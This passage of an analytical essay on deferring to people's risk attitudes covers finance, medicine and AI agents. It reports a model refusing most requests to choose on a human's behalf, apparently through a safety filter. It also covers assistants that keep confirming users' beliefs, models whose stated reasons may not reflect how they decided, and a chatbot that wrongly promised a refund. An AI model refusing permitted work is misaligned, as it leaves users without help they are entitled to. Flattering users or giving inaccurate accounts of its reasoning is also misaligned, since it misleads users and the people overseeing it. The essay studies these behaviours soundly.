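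For shares, stated risk tolerance accounted for 88 percent of the predictive weight with GPT-4o, 69 percent with GPT-5.4 Nano, 54 percent with GPT-5.4 Mini and 55 percent with the full GPT-5.4. Ross and Lo call this pattern "heuristic collapse", meaning that a decision which should depend on many factors comes to depend on one or two. They measure it by squaring each characteristic's share of the weight and adding up the squares:

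FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

The result is 1 if one characteristic decides everything, and 1/k if all k characteristics matter equally. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for shares, and risk tolerance accounts for nearly all of that, since 0.882² is about 0.78.

Ross and Lo object that the models respond to clients' willingness to take risks but largely ignore their capacity to take them. In an earlier study that Ross and Lo cite, Fieberg and colleagues found that 32 models responded to stated risk tolerance in the same way, and they considered this broadly appropriate. A model that follows stated tolerance at least defers to the client, which many of the Canadian advisers apparently did not. But deference alone doesn't meet the legal standard, because a client with a high stated tolerance but large debts and no savings should not get an aggressive portfolio.

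The size of the failure is harder to judge. If tolerance and capacity vary independently over similar ranges and the lower one always sets the limit, each should matter about equally. Capacity's share would be divided among several characteristics, such as savings, debts and income, while tolerance is only one. A share of 55 percent for tolerance is therefore not obviously too high, though 88 percent clearly is. GPT-5.4's cash allocation depended most on the client's liquid assets, so capacity had some influence. Ross and Lo could have tested this more directly by reporting what the models recommended to bold clients who couldn't afford a loss.

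They also required the models to search the web before answering, which made portfolios more diversified. But with the three GPT-5.4 models, it also made different clients' portfolios more alike. The weight on risk tolerance for shares fell with three of the models and rose from 54 to 63 percent with GPT-5.4 Mini. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better.

### Do people follow the advice?

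Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products. Participants earned a bonus that depended on how their portfolio performed in a simulation. After choosing, each saw one of two AI recommendations, randomly assigned, and could revise their choice. The recommendations came from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which had received the same information. GPT-4 Turbo's aggressive recommendation had an expected return 3.12 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's cautious one, and its volatility was 6.26 points higher.

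Choi and colleagues found that people who saw an aggressive recommendation chose more aggressive final portfolios than people who saw a cautious one. The average difference was 37 percent of the gap between the two recommendations (95 percent confidence interval 30 to 43 percent). About 81 percent of participants revised their portfolios. Of these, 95 percent moved towards the advice, and they made about half of the suggested change. A short explanation of the recommendation had no detectable effect on how closely people followed it.

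The advice changed how much risk people took without detectably improving the return they could expect for that risk. Each person saw a randomly chosen recommendation, so part of the risk in their final portfolios came from the recommendation rather than from their own attitude or circumstances. If an assistant inferred a user's risk tolerance from choices it had influenced, it would partly be measuring the effect of its own advice.

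Few participants could judge the advice well. After the task, 27 percent believed that their original portfolio offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but this was true for only 3 percent. The experiment used models from spring 2024. It had no group with a human adviser, so it doesn't show whether people trust AI advice more or less than advice from a person.

### Agreeing with the investor

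Sawant (2026) argues in *High-Stakes Personalization* that an investment assistant is "actively harmful" if it keeps confirming what its user already believes. Sawant draws on experience building InvestMate, a portfolio assistant that records why the user bought each holding and what would show that the reason no longer applies. When a holding's price falls, InvestMate checks the news against those conditions and warns the user if they are about to act against their own plan.

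Sawant gives the example of an investor who repeatedly breaks their own rule against buying more of a share while its price is plunging. InvestMate records both the rule and the habit and shows the user the conflict. Sawant reports that this once restrained an impulsive purchase, but that is one anecdote about one system, with no comparison group. Sawant also cites an experiment in which people preferred AI advisers with extroverted personalities even when their advice was worse, which suggests that users' approval is a poor measure of the quality of advice.

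The argument is convincing for beliefs. If a user thinks that a company's profits are rising when they are falling, the assistant should tell them. The argument does not apply directly to risk attitudes, which need not rest on a factual mistake. Sawant accepts this and wants the system to respect the investor's risk tolerance while challenging their reasons. Such a system would ask our client whether the fund has changed, other than in price, in any way that they had earlier said would make them sell.

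Regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to AI advice. ESMA's guidelines require firms that advise through software to tell clients how far humans are involved, to flag inconsistent answers and to test their algorithms regularly. If an error is likely to make advice unsuitable, the firm may have to suspend it. In the United States, the SEC proposed in 2023 that firms eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in technology that predicts or steers investors' behaviour, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The FCA instead introduced "targeted support". From April 2026, its rules allow firms to suggest products or actions designed for a group of people in similar circumstances, without fully assessing each person.

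### What the rules leave undecided about loss aversion

None of these rules requires an adviser to find out why a client fears losses. A client who needs the money, one who would hate to lose it and one who wrongly expects to be miserable for years can all give the same answer to ESMA's question about the largest acceptable loss. The Consumer Duty comes closest to addressing whether advisers should respect or correct these fears. The FCA's guidance on it warns firms not to exploit customers' behavioural biases, but firms can comply without correcting those biases.

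The rules don't fix a reference point for measuring losses either. The client with the $45,000 fund might once have told the adviser that they could accept a loss of 20 percent. The fund is now down 25 percent from its $60,000 peak, which is past that limit, but up 12.5 percent on the $40,000 they put in. ESMA's advice to ask about losses over a given period helps a little, because it makes the adviser specify the date from which losses are counted.

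The rules also do not settle whether an adviser should rely on the answers a client gave in a questionnaire while calm or on what the same client says over the telephone when frightened. Firms must update a client's profile when the client's circumstances change, but a market fall may change only the client's mood.

The SEC doesn't require a broker to find the one best product, and ESMA's tests exclude unsuitable advice but don't rank the suitable options. Two advisers could therefore follow the rules and still give the same client different advice, if both recommendations fit the client's profile. An adviser who regards the client's fear as an error could recommend holding the fund, and another who regards it as part of what the client values could recommend moving half of it into bonds.

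## Should doctors follow a patient's attitude to risk?

Doctors face much the same question as financial advisers, except that their patients' worst losses are permanent. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) studied this question in people with operable lung cancer. Surgery may give these patients better five-year survival and a longer life expectancy than radiation, but some die from the operation. The patients they interviewed were quite averse to any gamble that included immediate death. When McNeil and colleagues combined these attitudes with survival data, radiation was the better treatment for several of the patients.

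Patients' attitudes to risk were measured with a lottery, which *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment* (Bursztajn and Hamm, 1982) describes and criticises. A patient compares surviving for a fixed period with a gamble that gives equal chances of a long life and immediate death. The fixed period that the patient considers as good as the gamble gives one point on a curve of how much they value each length of life.

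To see how such an answer can change the choice of treatment, take the survival figures that McNeil's group used in a later study, which *Numbers do not add up* (2021) reproduces:

| Of 100 patients | Survive treatment | Alive at one year | Alive at five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 | 68 | 34 |
| Radiation | 100 | 77 | 22 |

Suppose, for simplicity, that patients who survive treatment but die within a year live for six months, those who die between the first and fifth years live for three years, and the rest live for ten. Surgery then gives an average of 4.5 years and radiation 4.0. A patient who finds five sure years as good as an even chance of ten years or immediate death should have surgery. Another patient might find just two sure years as good as that gamble. If we value survival at (years/10)^0.43, which fits that answer, surgery scores 0.603 and radiation 0.611, so radiation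 is slightly better. Radiation becomes the better choice only when the patient's answer is below about 2.4 years, so a patient has to be quite cautious for the recommendation to change.

The lottery doesn't show why a patient would settle for two years. They may want to see a grandchild born next spring, or they may value every year equally and hate the gamble. Bursztajn and Hamm add that a patient with a religious rule against suicide may refuse any lottery with a 50 percent chance of immediate death, and so appear more cautious about treatment than they are. Fear soon after a diagnosis could also make a patient's answers more cautious or less.

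Patients are not always cautious. Warner (2012), in *Gambling on cancer treatments*, reports on a study that asked over a hundred patients to choose between a safe therapy and a hopeful gamble. As Warner describes the choice, chemotherapy guarantees an extra year or two, while an experimental drug has a 10 percent chance of adding at least four years. A clear majority wanted the gamble. If the drug added exactly four years when it worked, it would add less than five months on average. Perhaps these patients compared their options with the long life they had expected before they fell ill, so even two more years looked like a loss.

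### The same treatments in different words

In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker and Sox found that how treatments are described also affects which one people choose. They asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and choose a treatment. Some read how many people survive each treatment, and others read how many die. According to *Numbers do not add up*, 75 percent of those who read about survival chose surgery, compared with 58 percent of those who read about deaths.

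Wording about deaths made people bolder in the disease problem but more cautious here, probably because "10 will die" draws attention to the risk of the operation, which radiation doesn't have. Surgery also looked better when people read life expectancies instead of the chances of surviving to various dates, and when they knew which treatment was which. All three groups showed these effects, so handing the decision to a physician would not remove them. A doctor trying to follow a patient's attitude to risk could record two different attitudes, depending on how the patient's leaflet was worded.

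### The standard gamble

To measure how bad an illness is, health economists ask patients to compare living with it to a gamble between full health and death. The chance of full health that would make the two equally good becomes the utility of living with the illness, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). This is the probability equivalence method again, which health economists call the standard gamble. Health services use these utilities to calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), in which a year at a utility of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a healthy year.

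The method gives the right number only if people maximise expected utility. Suppose a patient's true utility for life with the illness is 0.70, but the patient chooses as CPT predicts with the 1992 medians. The patient's reference point is life with the illness, so death counts as a loss. Loss aversion alone would raise the chance of recovery the patient asks for from 70 to 84 percent. Probability weighting alone would raise it to about 80 percent, because the patient overweights a small chance of death and underweights a large chance of recovery. Together they raise it to about 92.5 percent. A cure that actually adds 0.30 QALYs a year then seems to add only 0.075, and a health service might refuse to pay for it.

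That is a good reason to correct the answers when setting a budget for many patients, but a much weaker reason to operate on this patient at a risk they would refuse, given Thoma's arguments against acting on corrected utilities. Makins (2023) observes in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes* that researchers usually treat patients' attitudes to risk as a nuisance in measuring health, and seldom as something that should guide treatment. The standard gamble can't measure those attitudes because, as Buchak (2016) points out in *Why high-risk, non-expected-utility-maximizing gambles can be rational and beneficial*, it assumes that everybody has the same attitude to risk.

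### From patients' values to their risk attitudes

Most doctors accept that patients should judge how good or bad an outcome is. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981), in *Speech and survival*, interviewed 37 healthy firefighters and executives about cancer of the larynx. About 20 percent would choose radiation over surgery to keep their voices, although fewer patients survive with radiation. A doctor might think this a bad choice and still agree that the patient should decide.

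Makins argues that doctors should treat attitudes to risk in the same way. In his example, a doctor doesn't know whether a patient has "examplitis", which is mostly harmless, or "caseopathy", which is disabling. A treatment cures caseopathy but gives everyone unpleasant side effects. Suppose the chance of caseopathy is 10 percent and the patient values full health at 1, the side effects at 0.9 and untreated caseopathy at 0.1. Going without treatment then has an expected utility of 0.91, just above the 0.90 for taking it. A risk-averse patient with the same values and the risk function r(p) = p² would value going without treatment at only 0.83, and so would want the treatment. The doctor has to use somebody's attitude to risk, and Makins cites several studies that found doctors' own attitudes affect what they do.

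He gives two reasons for using the patient's attitude to risk. One is autonomy. A doctor who must choose for a patient can still respect them by choosing as they would have chosen, and people choose partly by how they feel about risk. The other is beneficence, the duty to promote the patient's well-being. A patient who prefers the safer option is probably better off with it, either because well-being consists in getting what one prefers or because people are good judges of their own interests.

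The argument from autonomy seems the stronger one for risk. People judge their own interests less reliably when they fear a loss, since they tend to overestimate how bad it will feel.

### The attitudes that patients endorse

Makins then describes two patients for whom simple deference goes wrong. One always makes the cautious choice about their health but dislikes this about themselves, because they have missed out on benefits they wanted. The other habitually takes risks, in medicine and elsewhere, and wishes they didn't. If a doctor copied either patient's usual choices, the patient would think the doctor had chosen badly.

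Makins concludes that doctors should defer to the attitudes that patients endorse on reflection, or "what they want themselves to want". This also helps answer an objection based on Buchak's theory. If a risk attitude is neither a belief nor a desire, it may be just a habit of deciding, like listing pros and cons, and nobody expects a doctor to copy that. Makins replies that patients can still have desires about their habits. He also doubts that the objection fits medicine. He told Weiss Goitiandia, in *Should Doctors Take More Risks When Treating Risk-Seeking Patients?*, that patients' preferences between sets of risks seem to have something to do with what they desire.

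Makins doesn't settle whether doctors should defer to irrational attitudes to risk. Patients may make unwise choices for themselves, but he says it would take further argument to show that someone choosing for them should make unwise choices too. He therefore leaves open the hardest case, in which a patient endorses an aversion to loss that others regard as an error.

### Objections from other ethicists

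*What about the reasonableness of patients' risk attitudes?* (2023), one of the commentaries the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published with the paper, argues that medicine isn't only about satisfying preferences. If there is an objective measure of health, a patient's attitude to risk could lead to worse health by that measure, and a doctor who tried to decide as if they were the patient would neglect this. The objection has some force for extreme attitudes, such as refusing a life-saving injection because of a one-in-a-million risk. It does little to settle the choice between surgery and radiation, because the objective facts there are the survival figures, and patients disagree about which set is better.

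Several commentators doubt that doctors could find out which attitudes to risk their patients endorse. *On the elusiveness of higher-order risk attitudes* (2023) is mainly about this problem. Others point out that many patients have never thought about it, and that some can no longer be asked. They also see no natural point at which to stop asking what a patient endorses, since a patient could disapprove of their own wish to be bolder and then doubt that disapproval. If only endorsed attitudes count, doctors could disregard the preferences of everyone who hasn't reflected, which makes the view more paternalistic than it first appears.

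Another commentary separates patients who endorse their own attitude to risk from patients who wish they had a different one. Deferring to the first group is fairly easy to justify. The second group includes cautious patients who wish they were braver. A doctor who acted on that wish would be imposing a risk that the patient would currently refuse, and the patient may still be terrified on the morning of the operation.

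Many people with obsessive-compulsive disorder think their own precautions are excessive, much like the patient who regrets their caution. One commentator argues that it is unclear from research on how they make decisions how irrational their attitudes to risk are, and therefore whether a doctor may set those attitudes aside. Other commentators worry that recording a patient's attitude to risk could replace a fuller conversation about what the patient wants and who they rely on.

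In his reply, Makins acknowledges the practical difficulty and describes a tension that any such view faces. If we tie well-being or autonomy closely to people's actual preferences, we must accept some preferences that seem obviously bad for them. But the further we move from actual preferences, the more we rely on someone else's idea of the patient. Reflective endorsement is a compromise between the two. The regress seems less serious in practice, because few people have a settled view even at the third level, and a doctor can stop at the last level where the patient has one. The shortage of evidence is harder to answer. The original paper notes that financial planners and other professionals have ways of measuring risk attitudes, but their questionnaires mostly measure the attitude a person has, and rarely whether the person is glad to have it.

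### Volunteers for HIV cure studies

The arguments so far have concerned caution, but some patients want to take more risk than their doctors think wise. *Addressing the Conundrum of Risk/Benefit Assessment* (Henderson, Peay and colleagues, 2017) explains that early trials of HIV cures carry uncertain and potentially high risks, with a minimal chance of clinical benefit. Some of these trials require volunteers to stop taking drugs that work.

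Suppose a cure has a value of 1 for a volunteer, life on the present drugs 0.8 and lasting harm 0.6. If a trial has a 5 percent chance of a cure, a 10 percent chance of harm and an 85 percent chance of changing nothing, its expected utility is 0.79, so an expected utility maximiser would decline to join. Someone with r(p) = √p, who gives extra weight to the better outcomes, would value the trial at about 0.83 and join.

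Buchak thinks this volunteer may be perfectly rational and that joining can be in their interests. On her view, nobody can say which gamble is good for a person without knowing how that person weighs good outcomes against bad ones. Research ethics committees should therefore ask whether some reasonable people would want to take part, rather than whether a typical one would. Researchers must then screen out volunteers who are too cautious for the trial. This would give cautious people more protection than they have now, because a trial that suits the typical person may be a bad choice for them.

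The screening would have to distinguish boldness from other motives. A volunteer may want to help science, so even a failed trial would have value for them. Or they may overestimate the chance of a cure, which the researcher should correct. Buchak suggests asking about hypothetical gambles with health, since people's attitudes to risk differ between health and money. Researchers could also ask which risky activities a volunteer has done in the past year and whether they endorse having done them, which is close to what Makins needs to know.

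A volunteer can see a result as a loss compared with life before HIV or as a gain compared with life now. She also suggests that the researcher explain both reference points and ask which one the volunteer thinks is right.

A researcher with hundreds of bold volunteers can predict that they will do worse on average than if they had stayed out of the study. Buchak replies that no volunteer experiences the average. This reply takes the user's side of Thoma's moral proxy problem, and it is more persuasive here than for a rescue service because the volunteers bear the medical risks themselves. It is less persuasive if people with HIV are bolder than others, since one group would then bear most of the burden of research. Buchak answers that the same group also gets the chance of a cure, but accepts that whether this is fair needs more discussion.

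### What the law on consent requires

Doctors in the United Kingdom don't have to adopt a patient's attitude to risk, but they must tell the patient about the risks that matter to that patient. The leading case is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes and was small, and she faced a 9 to 10 percent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this risk, because serious harm to the baby was unlikely and she thought women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he suffered severe disabilities.

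The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The judges added that percentages alone can't determine whether a risk is material. A one in a thousand risk to the voice may be material for a singer but not for most other people.

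The second half of that test requires doctors to learn something about how their patients see risk. But patients can only choose among the treatments that doctors mention. *Deference to patients' risk attitudes is contingent on medical norms* (2023) argues against Makins that shared decisions begin from a range of clinically appropriate options, which the doctor sets out. The Supreme Court confirmed this role in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), holding that a doctor need not discuss a treatment they don't consider reasonable, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgement.

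Professional guidelines can fix an attitude to risk before the patient arrives. British guidelines recommended that deaths from lung cancer surgery should not exceed 4 percent for removing a lobe of the lung and 8 percent for removing a whole lung. Dowie and Wildman criticised these guidelines in *Choosing the surgical mortality threshold for high risk patients*. They built a decision tree for removing a lobe in stage Ia lung cancer, using guessed values for one patient. In their model, surgery remained the best option until the risk of dying from it reached 36 percent.

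They treated the patient's values as already including an attitude to risk. If the numbers measured only how much the patient values each outcome, a cautious patient with r(p) = p² would accept surgery up to a risk of about 26 percent. Both thresholds are far above 4 percent, though different values would give different results. In *Treatment choice in gastric carcinoma*, Doubilet and McNeil (1982) calculated that surgery lengthens life on average for people up to age 80, but they made their recommendation conditional on the patient being neutral about risk or seeking it.

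### Do decision aids help?

A decision aid is a leaflet, video or program that sets out the options and the probabilities of their outcomes, and helps patients work out what matters to them. The 2024 update of the Cochrane review of these aids covers more than 200 randomised trials. People who used an aid knew more about their options, judged the probabilities more accurately and were more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values.

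This is good evidence that many patients choose differently once they understand the odds. It is weaker evidence about their attitudes to risk, because researchers usually check whether a choice fits how much the patient cares about particular benefits and harms. Two patients could give identical answers about how much they value a longer life and how bad it would be to die in surgery, then reasonably choose different treatments. If researchers counted one of those choices as a mismatch, they would be treating a difference in caution as a mistake.

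### AI proxies for patients

None of this helps a patient who has lost the capacity to decide. Relatives usually speak for these patients, but research cited in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) found that they get the patient's wishes wrong in about a third of cases. The team built ACPAgent, a prototype on OpenAI's GPT-4o that acts as a patient's proxy in advance care planning, in which people record their wishes for the end of life. Fifteen people aged 40 and over gave it their preferences and decided whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped in each of five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. After each decision, they saw the agent's recommendation.

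The participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7 percent), but in nine of these they had first chosen the opposite and changed their minds after reading the agent's reasons. The agent had therefore predicted the participant's first choice in only 56 cases, about 75 percent. Predicting the most common answer in each situation for everyone would have matched 53, though nobody could have known those answers beforehand. The study was small and meant to explore how people might use such a proxy, but it gives little sign that the agent had learned how individual participants differed.

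The agent also had no direct way to learn people's attitudes to risk. Participants told it which activities and goals of care mattered to them, and rated how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. Those ratings cover trade-offs between outcomes, but CPR is a gamble that may restore someone to their former life, leave them with brain damage or fail. Two people with the same ratings could disagree about whether a small chance of recovery is worth a larger chance of severe disability. The agent might infer some of this from the reasons people wrote down, but none of the questions were about risk.

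In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that would use the choices of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. Its estimates would reflect those people's attitudes to risk. *Novel assessment of risk tolerance in acute healthcare settings* (2025) suggests that older patients may accept more risk to their health than younger ones, and the model's estimates might reflect that difference. But the model would treat a bold patient from a cautious group as cautious. If the choices came from a survey that described treatments in terms of deaths, that wording would also affect the estimates.

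Brian Earp and colleagues have since proposed a personalised predictor, a language model trained on the patient's own writing and records. It could be more accurate for an unusual patient, although someone's emails about investments or mountaineering may be a poor guide to how they feel about surgery. Its accuracy would also be hard to interpret, because it could correctly predict that the cautious patient would refuse an operation even though this patient regrets that choice.

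A proxy could avoid some of these problems by asking while the patient is still well. It could describe an operation that offers a good chance of ten more years but carries a 10 percent risk of death, state that risk as both a survival rate and a death rate, and ask whether the patient would accept the operation. It could then ask whether the patient would want others to decide for them in the same way, or whether they consider themselves too cautious. The nine changes of mind in the ACPAgent study are a reason to record the patient's answers before the proxy offers any opinion.

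## Whose risk attitude should an AI agent act on?

A proxy that knows its patient would refuse an operation still needs a reason to refuse on the patient's behalf. An assistant that knows its user would turn down the $150/$100 coin flip is in the same position. Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, sets out three positions on choosing for someone else, given that reasonable people treat risk differently:

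- **Permissive.** The decision-maker may use any reasonable attitude to risk, including their own.
- **Required.** The decision-maker must use one particular attitude, such as neutrality or strong caution, whatever attitude either person has.
- **Deferential.** The decision-maker must use the other person's attitude, as far as they can find it out.

Under the permissive view, the assistant may accept or refuse the coin flip. It must accept if it is required to be risk-neutral, and refuse if it is required to defer to the person.

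Common practice doesn't clearly favour any of the three. Thoma cites a meta-analysis which found that what people choose for others has little to do with what they predict those others would choose. The philosopher Luc Bovens defends some freedom for the decision-maker, who may reasonably say that they can't risk a disaster while they are in charge. That reason depends on a sense of responsibility, so it applies more naturally to an assistant's developer than to the assistant.

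### Proxies and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues turn these positions into two designs. A proxy agent represents its user, as an executor represents the person who made the will, and should copy the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to get good results, and its developer sets its attitude to risk or limits the range of attitudes it can have.

They model the tool on the short menu of funds in a workplace pension. In one brokerage's menu, the conservative portfolio would have returned 8.1 percent a year between 1970 and 2014, with a maximum loss of 14 percent. The aggressive one would have returned 10 percent, with a maximum loss of 44.4 percent. The menu had no option to hold only shares or only bonds. Savers can choose from such a menu without describing their attitude to risk because they can see each option's record, but a proxy fitted to one user has no comparable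 record.

Many designs fall in between. A developer could let an assistant copy its user's risk attitude except at the extremes, or start it at neutral and let it move part of the way towards the user's attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards tools, but they think deference is the most plausible policy for an assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in its user's name.

### The adviser whose bet pays off

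Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that the choice depends largely on whether people value their risk attitudes in themselves or only as a means to something else. They imagine a fairly cautious person whose financial adviser has secretly made an extremely risky bet with their retirement savings. The bet could have lost everything, but it paid off, and the client has slightly more money than safe investments would have earned. The adviser has still deprived the client of something if the client minds having such risks taken with their savings, but not if the client's caution was only a way of getting money.

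The example is a poor test of deference, because hardly any reasonable attitude to risk would allow someone to stake everything for slightly more. The adviser acts wrongly on the permissive view too. Thoma's medical version is a better test. A patient can either lose two years of life for certain or take a 10 percent chance of losing 18 years, an average loss of 1.8 years. Either choice is reasonable. If a doctor picks the gamble for a patient who would have taken the certain loss, and the patient loses nothing, it is much less obvious that the patient has a complaint.

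Luck also makes it harder to judge whether an assistant has wronged someone. If it accepted the coin flip for a thousand users, about 500 would win and 500 would lose, though it made the same decision for all of them. The winners might be content, but the assistant had no more right to bet their money than the losers'. Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge that whether the client has lost anything is a narrower question than whether the adviser has wronged them.

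Thoma argues that if people value features of gambles in themselves, every usual reason for deferring to their values also applies to their risk attitudes. If the attitudes are only a means to other things they value, an assistant can serve the user's good with any reasonable attitude, and the remaining reason to defer is respect for autonomy. That reason is stronger the more the attitude matters to the person. Thoma compares risk attitudes with a habit of always picking the left-hand of two identical lettuces, which nobody needs to respect. Caution could matter as little as that, or it could be part of someone's character. A cautious person might also be happy for someone bolder to act for them.

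Buchak, who treats risk attitudes as means, still holds that we should defer to them when we know them. So the distinction alone doesn't settle the question. One person may also be cautious for both reasons. An assistant could ask its user, "If I took this bet without asking and you won, would you mind?" A user who would mind only after a loss probably cares mostly about the money.

### When the assistant doesn't know

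Buchak proposed in 2017 that when we choose for a person whose risk attitude is unknown, we choose as the most cautious reasonable person would. In her example, which Clatterbuck and colleagues repeat, a driver finds that the back seat belts in a shared car are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but doesn't need it to repair the belts and arrive late, even if all the passengers would rather have taken the risk.

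Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this counts the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. Treating exposure to losses as much worse is already risk averse. The harm of missed gains can be large. In the brokerage's figures, $10,000 would have grown to about $892,000 in the aggressive portfolio and about $390,000 in the conservative one. A saver whose assistant had chosen the conservative portfolio by default could reasonably complain.

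Buchak's later justification, as Thoma describes it, is that choosing for someone under risk is like dividing goods among the people they might become, and that the worst off of these people have the strongest claim to them. Thoma asks why that argument wouldn't also override someone's caution or boldness when we know their attitude. In a July 2026 talk, Buchak (2026) proposed a single framework for both cases, based on the same comparison with distributing benefits and burdens among people.

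Caution is sometimes the worse default. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that we may sometimes take a riskier option for another person even if it doesn't have the best average result, particularly when all the options are bad. Suppose a user has $1,900, owes $2,000 in rent tomorrow and will be evicted if they can't pay. Refusing the coin flip guarantees eviction, while accepting gives them an even chance of keeping their home.

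Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that Buchak's way of deriving rules for society from cautious individual choices can recommend options that every rational individual involved would reject. A developer could make a similar mistake by giving a million users the most cautious default if none of them wanted it.

For a small bet, the cautious default is still sensible for a day or two, because refusing one coin flip costs $25 on average and the assistant can ask before the next offer. Applying the same default to a pension for thirty years would be hard to defend.

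### Other people's risk and the developer's liability

A user's attitude to risk can justify only risks that are the user's to take. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of someone who is very averse to being late. A self-driving car that deferred to this attitude might drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit to have the best chance of arriving on time, which would endanger everyone else on the road. A developer therefore needs limits that the user can't switch off, whichever side it takes in Thoma's moral proxy problem.

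The harm can also be indirect. If many assistants bid boldly for flats or shares, cautious people may have to take risks they dislike or drop out of the market. No single assistant causes this, so a rule that each assistant should defer to its own user won't prevent it.

The coin flip puts only the user's money at stake, unless the $100 comes from a joint account. In that case the assistant would need to know the other owner's attitude as well.

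Developers have their own interest in the answer because they may share responsibility for what the assistant does. In September 2024, Clatterbuck and colleagues called the law on this "murky". A Canadian tribunal had held Air Canada to a refund that its chatbot wrongly promised, while an American car dealer did not have to honour a chatbot's offer of a car for $1.

A developer might try to pass responsibility to users by having the assistant ask them to approve each decision. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn against this, citing the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Uber had switched off an automatic braking system, and the car's system warned the safety driver 0.2 seconds before the impact. Prosecutors charged only the driver. An assistant that asks for approval of a bet a second before the offer expires would similarly make the user answerable for a decision they had no time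 to consider.

### Measuring the attitude to defer to

A proxy can defer only to an attitude that somebody has measured. Clatterbuck and colleagues reviewed the standard methods, which mostly ask people to choose between lotteries, and found that they give different levels of caution for the same person. The methods also rank people differently, so Ann may be more cautious than Ben by one method and less cautious by another. Holt and Laury found that people choose more cautiously when they can win real money, so hypothetical questions may understate how cautious people are.

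Clatterbuck and colleagues put more trust in people's actual behaviour and in their answers to a simple question about how willing they are to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, the answers were a fairly reliable guide to people's general attitude, and self-reports also predicted people's choices in experiments with real payoffs. Clatterbuck and colleagues would use the answers to sort users into five classes. Someone who answered 0 or 1 would reach the airport six hours before an international flight, someone in the middle three hours before, and someone who answered 9 or 10 one hour before. The assistant would then adjust separately for travel, money and health, because people's attitudes in different parts of life are related but far from identical.

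This is close to the opposite of ESMA's advice to financial firms, which is not to rely on clients' descriptions of themselves. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, too, an agent that saw people's choices did slightly better than one that read their instructions. A general question may be a good way to rank people by caution, but an assistant can't work out from an answer of 3 out of 10 whether $150 is enough to justify risking $100. The developer would usually have to decide which bets suit a 3, so a proxy built this way is partly a tool.

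### How current models choose

If nobody tells a model which attitude to risk to use, it will use the one it got from training. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured this attitude in nine models. One test offered each model a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and varied the sure amount to find where the model switched from the gamble to the sure amount. A risk-neutral model switches at about 10, which appears as roughly 9.5 in the study's estimates because the offers were whole numbers.

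They asked each model to choose for itself, for another AI and for a human whose preferences it had to estimate:

| Model | For itself | For another AI | For a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.48 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 9.58 | 8.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 9.48 | 7.98 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 9.18 | 7.76 |

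Five of the nine models, including Llama 4 Maverick, were more cautious when choosing for a human. The other four made much the same choices for everyone. Those choices are a poor estimate of a human's preferences, since most people in experiments like Holt and Laury's are risk averse.

In Buchak's theory, if every token is worth the same, switching at 7.98 implies that Opus 5 gives an even chance of the better result a weight of 7.98/20, or 0.40. At almost exactly that weight, someone who values every dollar equally is indifferent to the $150/$100 flip. By the same calculation, Kimi K3 would narrowly refuse the flip for its user, GLM-5.2 would narrowly accept it, and GPT-5.6 would accept it easily. The comparison is rough, because nobody could lose tokens in this test and a model might treat losses differently.

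Opus 5 and Gemini were more averse to risk when the stakes were higher. In Mikaelson and colleagues' dollar gambles, the models would give up about 5 percent of the average payoff to avoid the risk when that average was $10, and about 15 percent when it was $10 million. A developer who tested a model only on small sums would therefore misjudge how it handles a pension.

In 13 realistic scenarios, most of the models stayed close to risk neutral, but Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six. In one, the model had to choose between investing teachers' pensions for a certain 5.5 percent return and investing them with even chances of 12 percent and 2 percent. In a version with a slightly higher certain return, Opus 5 explained that a shortfall would hurt people who had no time to make it up. That reason is about people's capacity to bear losses rather than a taste for safety, and a good human adviser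 might give it. But models' explanations don't always reflect how they reached an answer.

Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models are more often neutral than older ones, mainly because they calculate the average and ignore the story around it. Among answers that followed the average, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35 percent with GPT-4o to 93 percent with GPT-5.6. This makes the models consistent. Opus 5's switching point varied much more between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens compared with 0.03 or less for GPT-5.6, Gemini and Grok 4.6. (Their text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but these figures show the reverse.)

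Claude Opus 5.5 often gave no answer, apparently because of a safety filter. It refused 69 percent of the requests to choose tokens for a human. In a scenario about its own autonomy, it refused 89 percent of requests when the gamble came first and 1 percent when the sure option came first.

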